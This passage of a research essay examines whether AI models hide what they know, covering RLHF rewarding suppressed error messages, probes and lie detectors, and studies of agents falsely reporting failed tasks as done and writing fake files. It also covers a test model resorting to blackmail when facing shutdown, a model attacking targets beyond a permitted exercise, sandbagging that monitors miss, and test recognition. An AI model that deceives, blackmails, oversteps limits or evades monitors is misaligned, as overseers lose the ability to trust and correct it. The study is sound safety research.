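Rewarding effort can also conflict with encouraging honesty when there is no supervisor to flatter. Häfner and Taylor's *On young Turks and yes men* (2022) studies an adviser who researches how much the principal should invest in a project. Paying her to do the research gives her a reason to misreport what she finds. She exaggerates her findings if the project is expensive and plays them down if it is cheap, though she never reverses their direction. The principal's best response is to commit to ignoring extreme recommendations about expensive projects and mild ones about cheap projects. The adviser's incentive to mislead comes entirely from the contract, so examining her goals before she signed would not have revealed it.

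### Estate agents and their own houses

Economists built these models with little data on how incentives affect workers. Prendergast (1999), in *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, noted that they had done little to assess the broad claims made for incentives. House sales allow an unusually direct comparison, because estate agents sometimes sell their own homes as well as their clients'.

An estate agent usually knows more than the seller about what a house could fetch, and the seller relies on the agent's advice about whether to accept an offer. *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that the seller typically pays a commission of 6 per cent of the price. The buyer's and seller's agents split this equally, and each passes about half of his share to his firm, which leaves the seller's agent with about 1.5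 per cent. If waiting for a better offer raised the price by $10,000, the seller would gain $9,400 and the agent about $150. The agent also pays for much of the marketing, so he has good reason to tell the seller that an early offer is fair.

Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared houses that agents sold for clients with houses that agents sold for themselves. Their data covered 98,000 sales in the suburbs of Chicago, including roughly 3,300 of agents' own houses. After allowing for observed characteristics, they found that agents' own houses sold for 3.7 per cent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, 3.7 per cent is $11,100. A client who sold too soon would lose about $10,400 of that after commission, while the agent would lose about $170.

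A real estate agent knows the market equally well whether he is selling his own house or a client's, and he keeps more of the price when the house is his own. Comparing the two kinds of sale therefore supports the view that incentives decide whether an information advantage does harm. But Levitt and Syverson (2005) also reported, in the working-paper version, that the distortions were larger where the agent's information advantage was larger. This second comparison is between clients whose agents have similar conflicts of interest but different information advantages, so the client's loss depends on both the agent's incentives and the size of his advantage.

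Sales records don't include what agents told their clients, so the study can't establish that agents concealed information. Agents might have described the market honestly but worked less hard for clients, which would be hidden action. Their own houses might also have been more attractive in ways that the data missed. The longer wait is consistent with agents advising clients to sell too early, but an agent could also hold out for a high price on his own house because he is patient.

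### Training on what people can see

Developers can reward concealment by accident. Many train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of a model's behaviour and training reinforces what they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, asked what happens when those people see only part of what the model did. A ChatGPT user, for example, may give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages the model read to produce it.

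In their model, each possible course of events has a true value to the person giving feedback. She sees only a log, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the log that leads her to expect the higher value. If the same events always produce the same log, training on enough of her comparisons favours the behaviour that looks best to her.

In one example, an assistant installs software. It first installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add an instruction that suppresses error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log shows only the driver, as it would if the assistant had stopped there. The person dislikes hidden failures more than open ones, by an amount that can be set at 1.

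Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time, and that when a log shows only the driver, the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped there or hid a failure. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5, but she values the log at −2, the average of 1 (if the assistant stopped) and −5 (if it hid a failure). She values an open failure correctly, at −4. She therefore prefers the log that hides the failure, and training teaches the assistant to suppress errors.

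If she believed that more than five in six such logs hid a failure, this would stop and training would favour open errors. But suspicion can also do damage. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and she thinks nine in ten logs that show only the driver hide a failure.

| What the assistant does after installing the driver | Even odds: true value | Even odds: how it looks | Long odds and a suspicious person: true value | Long odds and a suspicious person: how it looks |
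|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the next installation will probably fail, the assistant should stop after installing the driver. But stopping now looks like an attempt to hide something, so training favours trying the installation anyway, because the resulting error message would show that nothing is hidden.

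Lang and colleagues call the result with even odds deceptive inflation, in which a policy looks better to the person than the best policy does and leads her to overestimate its value by more. They call the result with long odds overjustification, in which she underestimates the policy's value by less than she would the best policy's, but the policy is worth less. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly one-hour meeting explaining last week's work to an adviser, when 15 minutes would have been enough. The adviser gets more information, but they lose the time they needed to discuss what to do next.

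They also proved that, when the same events always produce the same log, one or the other must occur whenever this kind of training selects a worse policy over the best one. The difference between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so this difference must be larger for it. Its average overestimate must therefore be larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its average underestimate must be smaller, which is overjustification.

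These definitions don't require the assistant to intend to deceive anyone. In the CUDA example, it chooses to suppress errors before it knows whether there will be any. It also has no hidden goal in the ordinary sense, because it has only learned what people rewarded.

The person who rates the assistant is worse off than the owner in Sobel and Crawford's model. The owner knows how the operator chooses his messages, so "high" leaves her uncertain but doesn't mislead her on average. The rater keeps the same belief about her logs while training adapts to it, so she can be wrong in the same direction every time. Lang and colleagues show that the discrepancy would disappear if she knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it. She could then work out that hiding errors is worth 3 on average without reading any logs. They regard this as unrealistic because people rarely know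 a model's policy in such detail.

Their own experiments are also far from real training. They simulated both the software task and the person, and mainly confirmed that the trained policy changes at about the points where the theory predicts. They cite two 2024 papers for evidence from language models, one by Denison and colleagues and one by Wen and colleagues.

The view's supporters can fairly blame the reward, but the reward went wrong because the person couldn't see the errors. If she saw everything, her comparisons would determine the best policy, even if her values and the assistant's training method stayed the same. The missing information led to the bad objective, as it did with the planner that guarded the diamond.

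Lang and colleagues tried to correct the reward without showing the simulated person more, by telling the learning algorithm what she believed on seeing each log. In three of four cases, the algorithm then found the best policy when ordinary training had not, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. It failed on the CUDA example with even odds. Modelling her beliefs can correct for how she misreads a log, but a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so her comparisons can't show how she values these two outcomes separately. A reward function that assigns a very high value to success with errors suppressed could fit her feedback perfectly and still teach the assistant to hide errors.

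### Silence without a motive

LaCroix rejects the view's central claim, at least for people. In his account of the economics, conflicting incentives are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a principal-agent problem.

Cheap talk offers a case in his favour. Sobel and Crawford's model always has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the message, even when the bias is zero. If the owner never listens, the operator has no reason to choose his words carefully, and if his words mean nothing, she is right not to listen. She sets the water at 5 metres every time and loses 8.3, although they both want the same thing. So private knowledge can do harm even when nobody gains by keeping it private. But the operator isn't concealing the reading in any useful sense. He would be glad if she started to listen, and in practice one conversation about what his words mean would probably solve the problem.

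A friendly agent may also not know what matters to his principal. The operator might notice a colony of rare newts on the dry bed of the reservoir. He wants the owner to do well but doesn't know that she would forgo a season's water to save the newts, so he fills the reservoir without telling her about them. LaCroix refers to research on assistance games, in which an AI system tries to help a person whose preferences it has to infer from limited signals. Each may know things about the world that the other doesn't. Like the operator, such a system could leave out an important fact because it doesn't know that the fact matters to the person.

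The principal can tell failed communication from concealment by making her interest plain, but only if she can check the answer. If she asks the operator whether anything lives on the reservoir bed, he tells her about the newts, whereas the operator with boats still says "sound" when she asks whether the gauge shows a crack. A developer who asks a model about a security flaw must also be able to check the answer to tell the two apart.

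The human simulator gives the judges' mistaken conclusion even when the question is clear, so it is not a case of failed communication. The assistant that suppresses error messages is also closer to concealment, because telling it that the person wants to know about failures would not change what her feedback rewards. In both cases the reward explains the behaviour, as the view holds, even though nobody chose the reward to keep the person ignorant.

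LaCroix treats AI systems differently from people on this point. He argues that a system has no values except the objectives its developers give it, and that these can cause misalignment because nobody can specify them completely and correctly. His example is software that predicts where crimes will happen. Its developers want to direct police to future crimes but can't observe them, so they train the software on past arrests, which depend heavily on where police patrolled. The software sends more officers to the same neighbourhoods, where they make more arrests, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction.

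Missing information also produced that bad objective, but here the software lacks the information too. It can't report crimes that nobody recorded, no matter how its developers reward it. The dam's owner has a better chance of learning the truth from her operator, because he has read the gauge.

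## Whether models know things they do not report

The dam's operator and the vault's predictor, who each know a fact that their principal lacks, are invented examples, and only experiments can settle whether real models have such knowledge. If a model knows no more than it says, ELK describes a problem that no present system has, and people who want better answers need a better-informed model. If it knows more than it says and researchers can read the rest from its internal computation, they can remove the asymmetry without changing the model's goals, just as the dam's owner could by reading the gauge herself. Hidden knowledge is therefore the central problem only if models have knowledge they do not report and that knowledge is hard to read reliably. If concealment instead follows from goals or rewards, we would expect models to have little unreported knowledge where nothing rewards silence.

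### What counts as knowing

Researchers have to decide what counts as evidence that a neural network knows something, because it doesn't store its beliefs as a list of sentences. The main experiments rely on four tests.

| Test | A model knows a fact if | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | It scores the right answer above plausible wrong ones | The researchers have the right answer and a fair set of wrong ones |
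| Reading | A simple formula recovers the fact from its internal numbers | The formula picks out the model's belief, and not something that usually goes along with it |
| Use | It acts on the fact, for instance by obeying a coded instruction | Nothing else explains the behaviour |
| Changed circumstances | It states the fact when the question comes in another form | Its belief stays the same when the circumstances change |

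These tests can give different results. A model might use a grammar rule correctly in every sentence it writes, even though no simple formula recovers the rule from its internal numbers.

### How a linear probe reads a belief

As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A linear probe is a formula that turns the activations at one layer into a single score. Suppose that a model has read thousands of engineers' reports, and a researcher wants to know whether it takes a particular dam to be sound. She would proceed as follows:

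1. She collects true and false statements about dams whose condition the engineers have already settled.
2. She runs the model on each statement and records the activations *h* at one layer.
3. She looks for a weight for each activation, together written *w*, and a constant *b*, such that *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)) is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.
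4. She does the same for the other layers and keeps the probe that does best on statements she had held back.
5. She runs the model on the statement "This dam is sound" and calculates *p*.

The formula is too simple to determine a dam's condition by itself, so if it succeeds on the statements she held back, the model has probably already done most of the computation.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a probe to compare the knowledge in three small language models with what the models express. They asked about 1,700 questions with one right answer, such as who wrote a certain book. For each question they drew 1,000 answers from the model, added the right answer if it was missing, and had another language model mark them all. They scored each answer in several ways, some using only the model's output, such as the chance that it would write that answer, and one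 using the probe. For each kind of score, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted the pairs in which the right answer scored higher. They call knowledge hidden if the probe ranks the pairs better than any score based on output.

One of the questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Candidate answer | Right? | Chance that the model writes it | Chance that it answers "True" when asked to check it | Probe's score |
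|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer ranks higher in three pairs when answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, in five when ranked by the model's own check, and in all eight when ranked by the probe. The probe's scores are still low, with even the highest below one half.

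The probe did better than every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its relative advantage averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. In 9 per cent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts.

These figures may overstate the surplus. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled examples but not the output-based scores, so some of the probe's advantage may come from that training. They tried to limit this effect by training the probe mostly on questions the model could already answer and by keeping the test facts out of the training set. They tried only one kind of probe, though, and a better one might find more knowledge.

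A language model gets no reward for withholding the name of a bus's manufacturer, so private knowledge can stay private without any goal or reward to explain it, contrary to what the fourth view would suggest. Gekhman and colleagues compare the effect to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. The practical loss was modest. The models' most likely answer was right 21 per cent of the time, and letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 24 per cent. It would have been 32 per cent if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

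### What else a probe might find

A probe can succeed on settled cases without reading the model's belief about the dam. Suppose only two activations matter. One is 1 if the dam is sound and −1 if it is cracked. The other is 2 if inspectors would think the dam sound and −2 if they would think it cracked. The inspectors were right about every dam in the training set, so the two activations always had the same sign on those dams.

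The researcher could put a weight of 1 on the activation for the dam and ignore the one for the inspectors, or put a weight of 0.5 on the activation for the inspectors and ignore the one for the dam. Both probes give a score of 1 for every sound dam and −1 for every cracked one. Standard training also penalises large weights, and the probe with the smallest penalty that gives those scores uses both activations, with a weight of 0.2 for the dam and 0.4 for the inspectors. If a dam has a crack that the inspectors would miss, the activations are −1 and 2. The score is then −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, so the probe classifies the dam as sound and acts as a small human simulator. If the activation for the dam had been the larger of the two, the same training would have produced a probe that caught the crack.

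Probes can also end up detecting the answer that the model is about to give. To observe this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained a separate copy of each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, which made 96 models in all. Each model answered correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and made a particular mistake if "Bob" did. In one set, the models accepted a sum for "Bob" only if its first digit was one too high, as in 45 + 32 = 87.

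Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer matches the truth, and tested them on Bob's, where it doesn't. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. In the hardest version, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one that had learned the correct answers from Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, closing about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. Without the jump in difficulty, it closed 89 per cent of the gap.

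Probes on the middle layers usually matched the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers, presumably because the network was by then computing its reply. A researcher who chose a layer only by its results on Alice's prompts could easily pick a bad one.

The experiment shows that a model can give a false answer while retaining a readable trace of the true one. But these models had to retain the truth because the same network also had to answer correctly for Alice. A model trained only on mistaken labels would have no such need. Bob's mistakes also followed simple rules, which probably made them easier to distinguish from the truth than an expert's considered but mistaken opinion would be.

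### Secrets and lies that researchers trained into models

The model makes no attempt to hide Bob's errors. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they had it. One model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never writes it. Another follows an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, but won't reveal the instruction's content. A third gives advice suited to a woman, or in another version to a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. Cywiński and colleagues checked that the models knew the secrets by giving them tasks that required this knowledge. The models did about as well as the original versions did with the secret written in the prompt.

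A smaller language model then acted as auditor and tried to guess each secret. The most effective trick was to begin the model's answer with words such as "My secret is" and let the model continue. With this trick, the auditor guessed the coded instruction and the user's gender correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Having the model write the user's next message worked about as well. The secret word was much harder to get with direct questions, although combining these tricks with a request for the word in another language helped.

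Reading the models' activations also helped the auditor, but less. When someone asks directly for a secret, a model can refuse without computing it, so the activations may not contain the secret at that moment. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that questioning and internal readings were both effective on a secret-word model. In a draft of the later paper, internal readings of the secret-word model did unrealistically well because its training included no ordinary conversation and had biased its activations towards the secret. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by mixing in ten times as many unrelated examples.

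These results suggest that people can recover some hidden knowledge with little effort and without changing the model's goals. But the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. A model with no secret would also complete the sentence "My secret is", and someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell whether the model had made it up.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to the conditions of ELK in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They let no technique learn from labelled examples of the situations in which they would test it. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. In two of their five test cases, an ordinary Claude model gave false answers under pressure. In the other three, researchers had trained a model to hide something. One hid its skill at mathematics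 unless a password appeared, one hid an instruction in a cipher, and one hid its aim of pleasing the systems that score its answers.

The models were initially honest 27 per cent of the time. Training them on confessions unrelated to the tests raised this to 52 per cent, and adding a prompt that called for honesty raised it to 65 per cent. To detect lies, the researchers quoted a model's statement back to it and asked whether it was false, which gave an AUROC of 0.82. Their best technique reached 0.88. Training a model to lie had generally not taught it to defend the lie when it was questioned in a different way.

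Wang and colleagues dropped probes for truth after the probes did badly in early tests. Mallen and colleagues had better results, but they trained their probes on questions of the same kind as the test questions, while Wang and colleagues could use only general statements of fact. In a version of the multiple-choice test with a smaller Claude model, a pattern of activations that stood for "correct multiple-choice answer" exposed every false answer. But the pattern applied to only one kind of question, and the researchers wanted a tool that would work on any.

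A second persona trained into the model to always be honest still sometimes lied. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also trains a persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of building a separate tool to read its activations.

It isn't always clear that these models were lying. Without its password, the mathematics model may believe its wrong answers. Wang and colleagues had it write the user's next message and found that the imagined user objected to 77 per cent of the wrong solutions, which suggests that the model could recognise the errors. But the imagined user also objected to 40 per cent of the right ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving argue in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes it hard to interpret a lie detector's success or failure on them. They offer a firmer test, using 13 models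 whose beliefs they verified in the models' written reasoning, but ELK is most concerned with beliefs that models don't write down.

Some cases arise outside the laboratory. Chinese developers train models to censor politically sensitive subjects, and Qwen3 models often say false things about the Tiananmen protests. They occasionally answer correctly, so the training seems to have suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

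Even a perfect lie detector would leave much of the problem unsolved. As a 2026 post on Anthropic's research blog points out, it can score only what a model asserts, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. For example, the detector would not catch a sub-agent that says nothing about a corrupt backup.

### Words that a model could say but doesn't

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a tool, the Jacobian lens, that doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. It takes the activations at one point in a Claude model and lists the words they dispose the model to output, either immediately or later in the text. To build it, the researchers measured how a small change in one layer's activations would change those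 at the final layer, which determine the model's next word, and averaged these effects over 1,000 texts. Averaging separates a general disposition to output a word from how the model is using that word in a particular text.

When the team told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange" although the model wrote only the sentence. The lens also picked up facts about the world, showing that a model had noticed a bug in some code and had recognised what a protein does from its raw sequence. In a safety test before one model's release, a software tool gave the model a wrong value. The model replaced it with the correct one and told nobody, although it had not been trained to hide that particular fact, while the lens showed the word "secret".

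Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the readings affect what the model says. They asked a model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced that part of the activations with the part that stands for "rugby", the model named rugby. They also split the model's fuller representation of each concept into the part the lens can read and the rest, and swapped each separately. The readable part accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the representation, but swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest.

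The other 93 per cent also affects the model's output. In another experiment, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The word "adjective" appeared in the lens when the model was asked what part of speech would come next, but not when it was asked only for the next word. It still chose an adjective in the second case, so it was using a fact about the sentence that it wasn't ready to state.

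This is evidence both for and against the ELK view. Real models hold usable facts that they don't report, and a general tool can read some of them. But the lens finds what a model is disposed to say. The vault's predictor has learned only to forecast footage, so it may never be disposed to say that a thief has tampered with the camera. The lens is also limited mainly to ideas that a single token in the model's vocabulary can express, and Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all of a model's strategic reasoning passes through the part they can read.

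### Confirming a reading without the answer

The researchers in all these studies could check their readings. Gekhman and colleagues took the right answers from a database, Mallen and colleagues wrote Bob's mistakes themselves, and Cywiński and colleagues planted the secrets. Gurnee and colleagues could compare the words the lens showed with a transcript they understood. In ELK the overseer has nothing to compare the reading with, so she needs some other reason to trust it.

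She could check whether the readings are consistent. Mallen and colleagues tested one method that looks for a probe without using labels, by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to about 1. Such probes rarely followed Bob's answers, but they closed only 54 per cent of the gap on hard questions. For one model, their success disappeared when the wording of the questions varied. Consistency also can't rule out a human simulator. Inspectors who think a dam has a 90 per cent chance of being sound also think it has a 10 per cent chance of not being sound, so a probe that reads their opinion passes the test.

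She could also change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Gurnee and colleagues did this in a test where a model, acting as an office assistant, discovers material it could use to blackmail the executive who plans to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When they removed the activations for such words, the share of runs in which the model called the situation a test in its written reasoning fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. This is good evidence that the model was using the representation they had found, but weaker evidence about what a representation means when nobody knows the facts. A planner that optimises for good footage might use both the diamond's true position and the judges' likely opinion, so changing either would change its plans.

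Mallen and colleagues suggest a more modest standard, under which a probe can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the other sources, provided that it makes different mistakes. Suppose that inspectors and a probe are each wrong about one dam in ten. If their mistakes are independent, they agree about 82 dams in 100 and are right about 81 of those. If the probe only copies the inspectors, they agree about all 100 and are wrong about ten. The owner can count the disagreements without knowing the condition of any dam, and if there are none, she should suspect that the probe is copying the inspectors. But when they disagree, she doesn't know which is right.

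A better experiment would use facts that nobody knows yet but that someone will discover later, such as flaws in software. Researchers could train a probe on old programs whose flaws are well known and run the model on 1,000 newer programs that experts have examined and cleared. Before anyone looked further, they would record the probe's reading for each program, the model's answer to a direct question, and the experts' confidence. A second team would then search the same programs for much longer.

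Suppose the second team finds flaws in 50 of them. A probe that had learned only to read expert opinion would flag those 50 at no higher a rate than the other 950, once the researchers had allowed for differences in the experts' confidence. If it flagged 30 of the 50 and only 19 of the rest, it would be reading something the experts didn't know. If the model had also answered that those 30 programs were safe, its answers would be present-day cases of the problem ELK describes.

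If the probe found nothing, the researchers would need to know whether the model had noticed the flaws. They could ask the model to predict beforehand what each program would do with various inputs, much as the vault's predictor forecasts footage, and keep the predictions sealed. If the model correctly predicted a crash that the experts had ruled out, it must have had some of the relevant information, even if the probe missed it.

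None of the studies above ran this kind of test, and it would remove only part of the limit, because it can score a probe only on flaws that the second team finds. If both teams missed a flaw, as they would miss the attack through the camera's transistors, the researchers would have to assume that the probe works as well on it as it did on the flaws that were found.

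## Whether models conceal what they know about their situation and the consequences of their actions

A model can fail to report a fact without concealing it. The small language models that ranked the Volvo bus's maker correctly but almost never named it had nothing to gain from the wrong answer. To show concealment, researchers have to establish that a model had a fact and then withheld or misstated it. The evidence for this is strong when the fact is how a task turned out, harder to interpret when it is whether the model is in a test, and thin when it is what harm the model expects a plan to do.

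### A trader with an inside tip

In 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play an investment manager at a simulated firm. GPT-4 received an inside tip that company policy forbade it to trade on. If it traded anyway, its boss asked whether it had inside information when it decided to trade. The prompt didn't tell GPT-4 to lie, but Shkolnikov (2026) reports in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that it used the tip and then avoided disclosing it.

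The tip was in the text GPT-4 had read, so it clearly had the information. The boss saw the trade but not the tip, much as the dam's owner could watch the sluice but not the gauge. But the owner needed the reading to decide whether to fill the reservoir, while the boss wanted to know whether GPT-4 had broken a rule. Even if someone had sent her the same tip, she couldn't have told whether GPT-4 had relied on it. So GPT-4 mainly hid an action, its use of the tip.

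### Statements compared with beliefs

Researchers had planted the trader's tip, so they didn't need to ask GPT-4 what it believed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests models on facts they learned in training. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact. Ren and colleagues also ask about the fact neutrally three times, then ask two questions about related details if the answer is a yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief and count a contrary statement under pressure as a lie. They don't count evasive answers, or false statements by a model whose neutral answers disagree, as lies.

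Of ten well-known models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6 per cent of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0 per cent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. When a follow-up question took GPT-4o out of its role, its answer about whether it had lied matched the researchers' label in 83.6 per cent of cases.

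Ren and colleagues count only false statements as lies, so their test does not cover silence, such as when an operator never mentions the crack in the dam.

It is also often unclear whom the model would be deceiving. In some examples the user asks for a text that would mislead somebody else, so the model is doing what its principal wants. The examples closest to the dam's gauge are in a category where, as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it, the model is given facts privately and encouraged to tell the user a false story. The user lacks the facts, but whoever wrote the private instructions has them and wants the user misled. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models will contradict their own beliefs under pressure, but weaker evidence that they will deceive the party they are working for.

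### Failed tasks reported as finished

That evidence comes from agents whose users want an accurate report. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with an obstacle. The user saw only the agent's final report.

| Obstacle | What the agent could observe | Runs in which it didn't report the problem, averaged over the models |
|---|---|---|
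| The tool for reading files was broken | An error message | 63% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | The text of the file | 76% |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name was not | An error message, and the other file | 54% (and it used the other file) |
| The agent had no tool for downloading a file | The list of its tools | 72% |
| The file to download didn't exist | A fruitless search | 61% |

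The agent wrote a fake version of the file and saved it under the requested name in 22 per cent of runs when it had no download tool, and in 45 per cent when the file didn't exist. Guo and colleagues counted a file as fake only if neither it nor the agent's report contained any hint that the contents were made up.

An agent that has just written a file has the information that it didn't download it. The evidence is almost as clear in some other runs, such as one where the agent recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose of a medicine. The evidence is weaker when the file lacked the answer, because no tool reported an error and the agent may have misread the text. That task also had the highest rate, so the averages probably include some honest mistakes.

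The dam's owner could get a friendly operator to tell her about the newts by saying that she cared about them. Guo and colleagues tried something similar with three of the models, adding an instruction not to guess and to report any problem. Unreported problems fell from 64 to 25 per cent of runs for one model, from 78 to 30 for another, and from 83 to 50 for the third. Much of the silence therefore came from not knowing, or not giving weight to, what the user wanted, but some of it continued after the user had made this clear.

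In these runs, the hidden information is whether the requested file exists, which only the agent has checked, and the hidden action is the agent's writing of a fake. A user who could see every command but none of the results would discover the fake but still not know whether the requested file existed.

Newer models do better on tests of this kind. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention a broken search tool ten times as often as Astra did, and misrepresented its coding work four times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) gives some idea of ordinary use by sorting 6,623 failures that users had described. In only 1.9 per cent of them had the agent merely appeared to succeed, while in 13 per cent it had ignored an explicit instruction.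 These figures leave out any false successes that users didn't discover.

### Tests that the model recognises

Someone who tests a model knows that it is a test but may not know whether the model has recognised this. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. A model can recognise a test without saying so, or say so without acting on it.

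*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared what six models' activations represented about being in a test with what the models wrote about it, and found that the two differed. In one family of models, the awareness was present before any training to follow instructions, grew while the models learned from examples of good answers, and then stayed stable. A model can therefore recognise a test without having learned to deceive.

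If a model can recognise when it is being tested, its behaviour in tests may not reveal how it would behave in ordinary use, which leaves the developer with a problem of hidden type. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model would misbehave in ordinary use, and that such a model behaves well in tests it recognises and misbehaves in all others. If it has an even chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, ten clean results reduce the 20 per cent to about 1 in 4,000. If instead all ten tests share a clue that the model has an even chance of spotting, it recognises either all of them or none. Ten clean results then reduce the 20 per cent only to 11 per cent, the same as one clean result would, so running more tests helps only if they don't share the clue.

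Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined Astra before its release in September 2026. The possibility that it was in a test appeared in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. For GPT-5.5, an older model, the rate at the high setting was 27.7 per cent. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

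More realistic tests reduce the problem. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to coding agents, with another model simulating the tools. Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in 9.6 per cent of these runs, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks where neither model expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious violations than Sol, though the models may have had suspicions that they didn't write down.

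Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where the obvious routes had failed. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, but in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and was sometimes right about the flaws it noticed. If it attacked only because it had worked out that nobody could be hurt, the result is weak evidence of how it would treat real targets. AISI adds that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside the permitted limits.

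### How much the written reasoning gives away

Apollo's figures come from Astra's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Developers also use this text to look for misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

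OpenAI compares three automated monitors. One sees only the model's reasoning, another sees only its actions and their results, and a third sees everything. Watching actions is enough to catch many severe violations, since deleting a database looks bad whatever the model was thinking. It is not enough when a model deliberately does badly on a test, because a model that didn't know the right answers could give the same wrong ones. Astra underperformed in this way without getting caught when OpenAI asked it to.

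Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. But just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning sometimes led it to write much less. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide a line of reasoning inside unrelated text.

Part of the decline may have occurred because Astra needs to write less down, which leaves its overseers with less to read even if it isn't trying to hide anything. Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew along with this ability. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning in training.

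### The harm a plan would do

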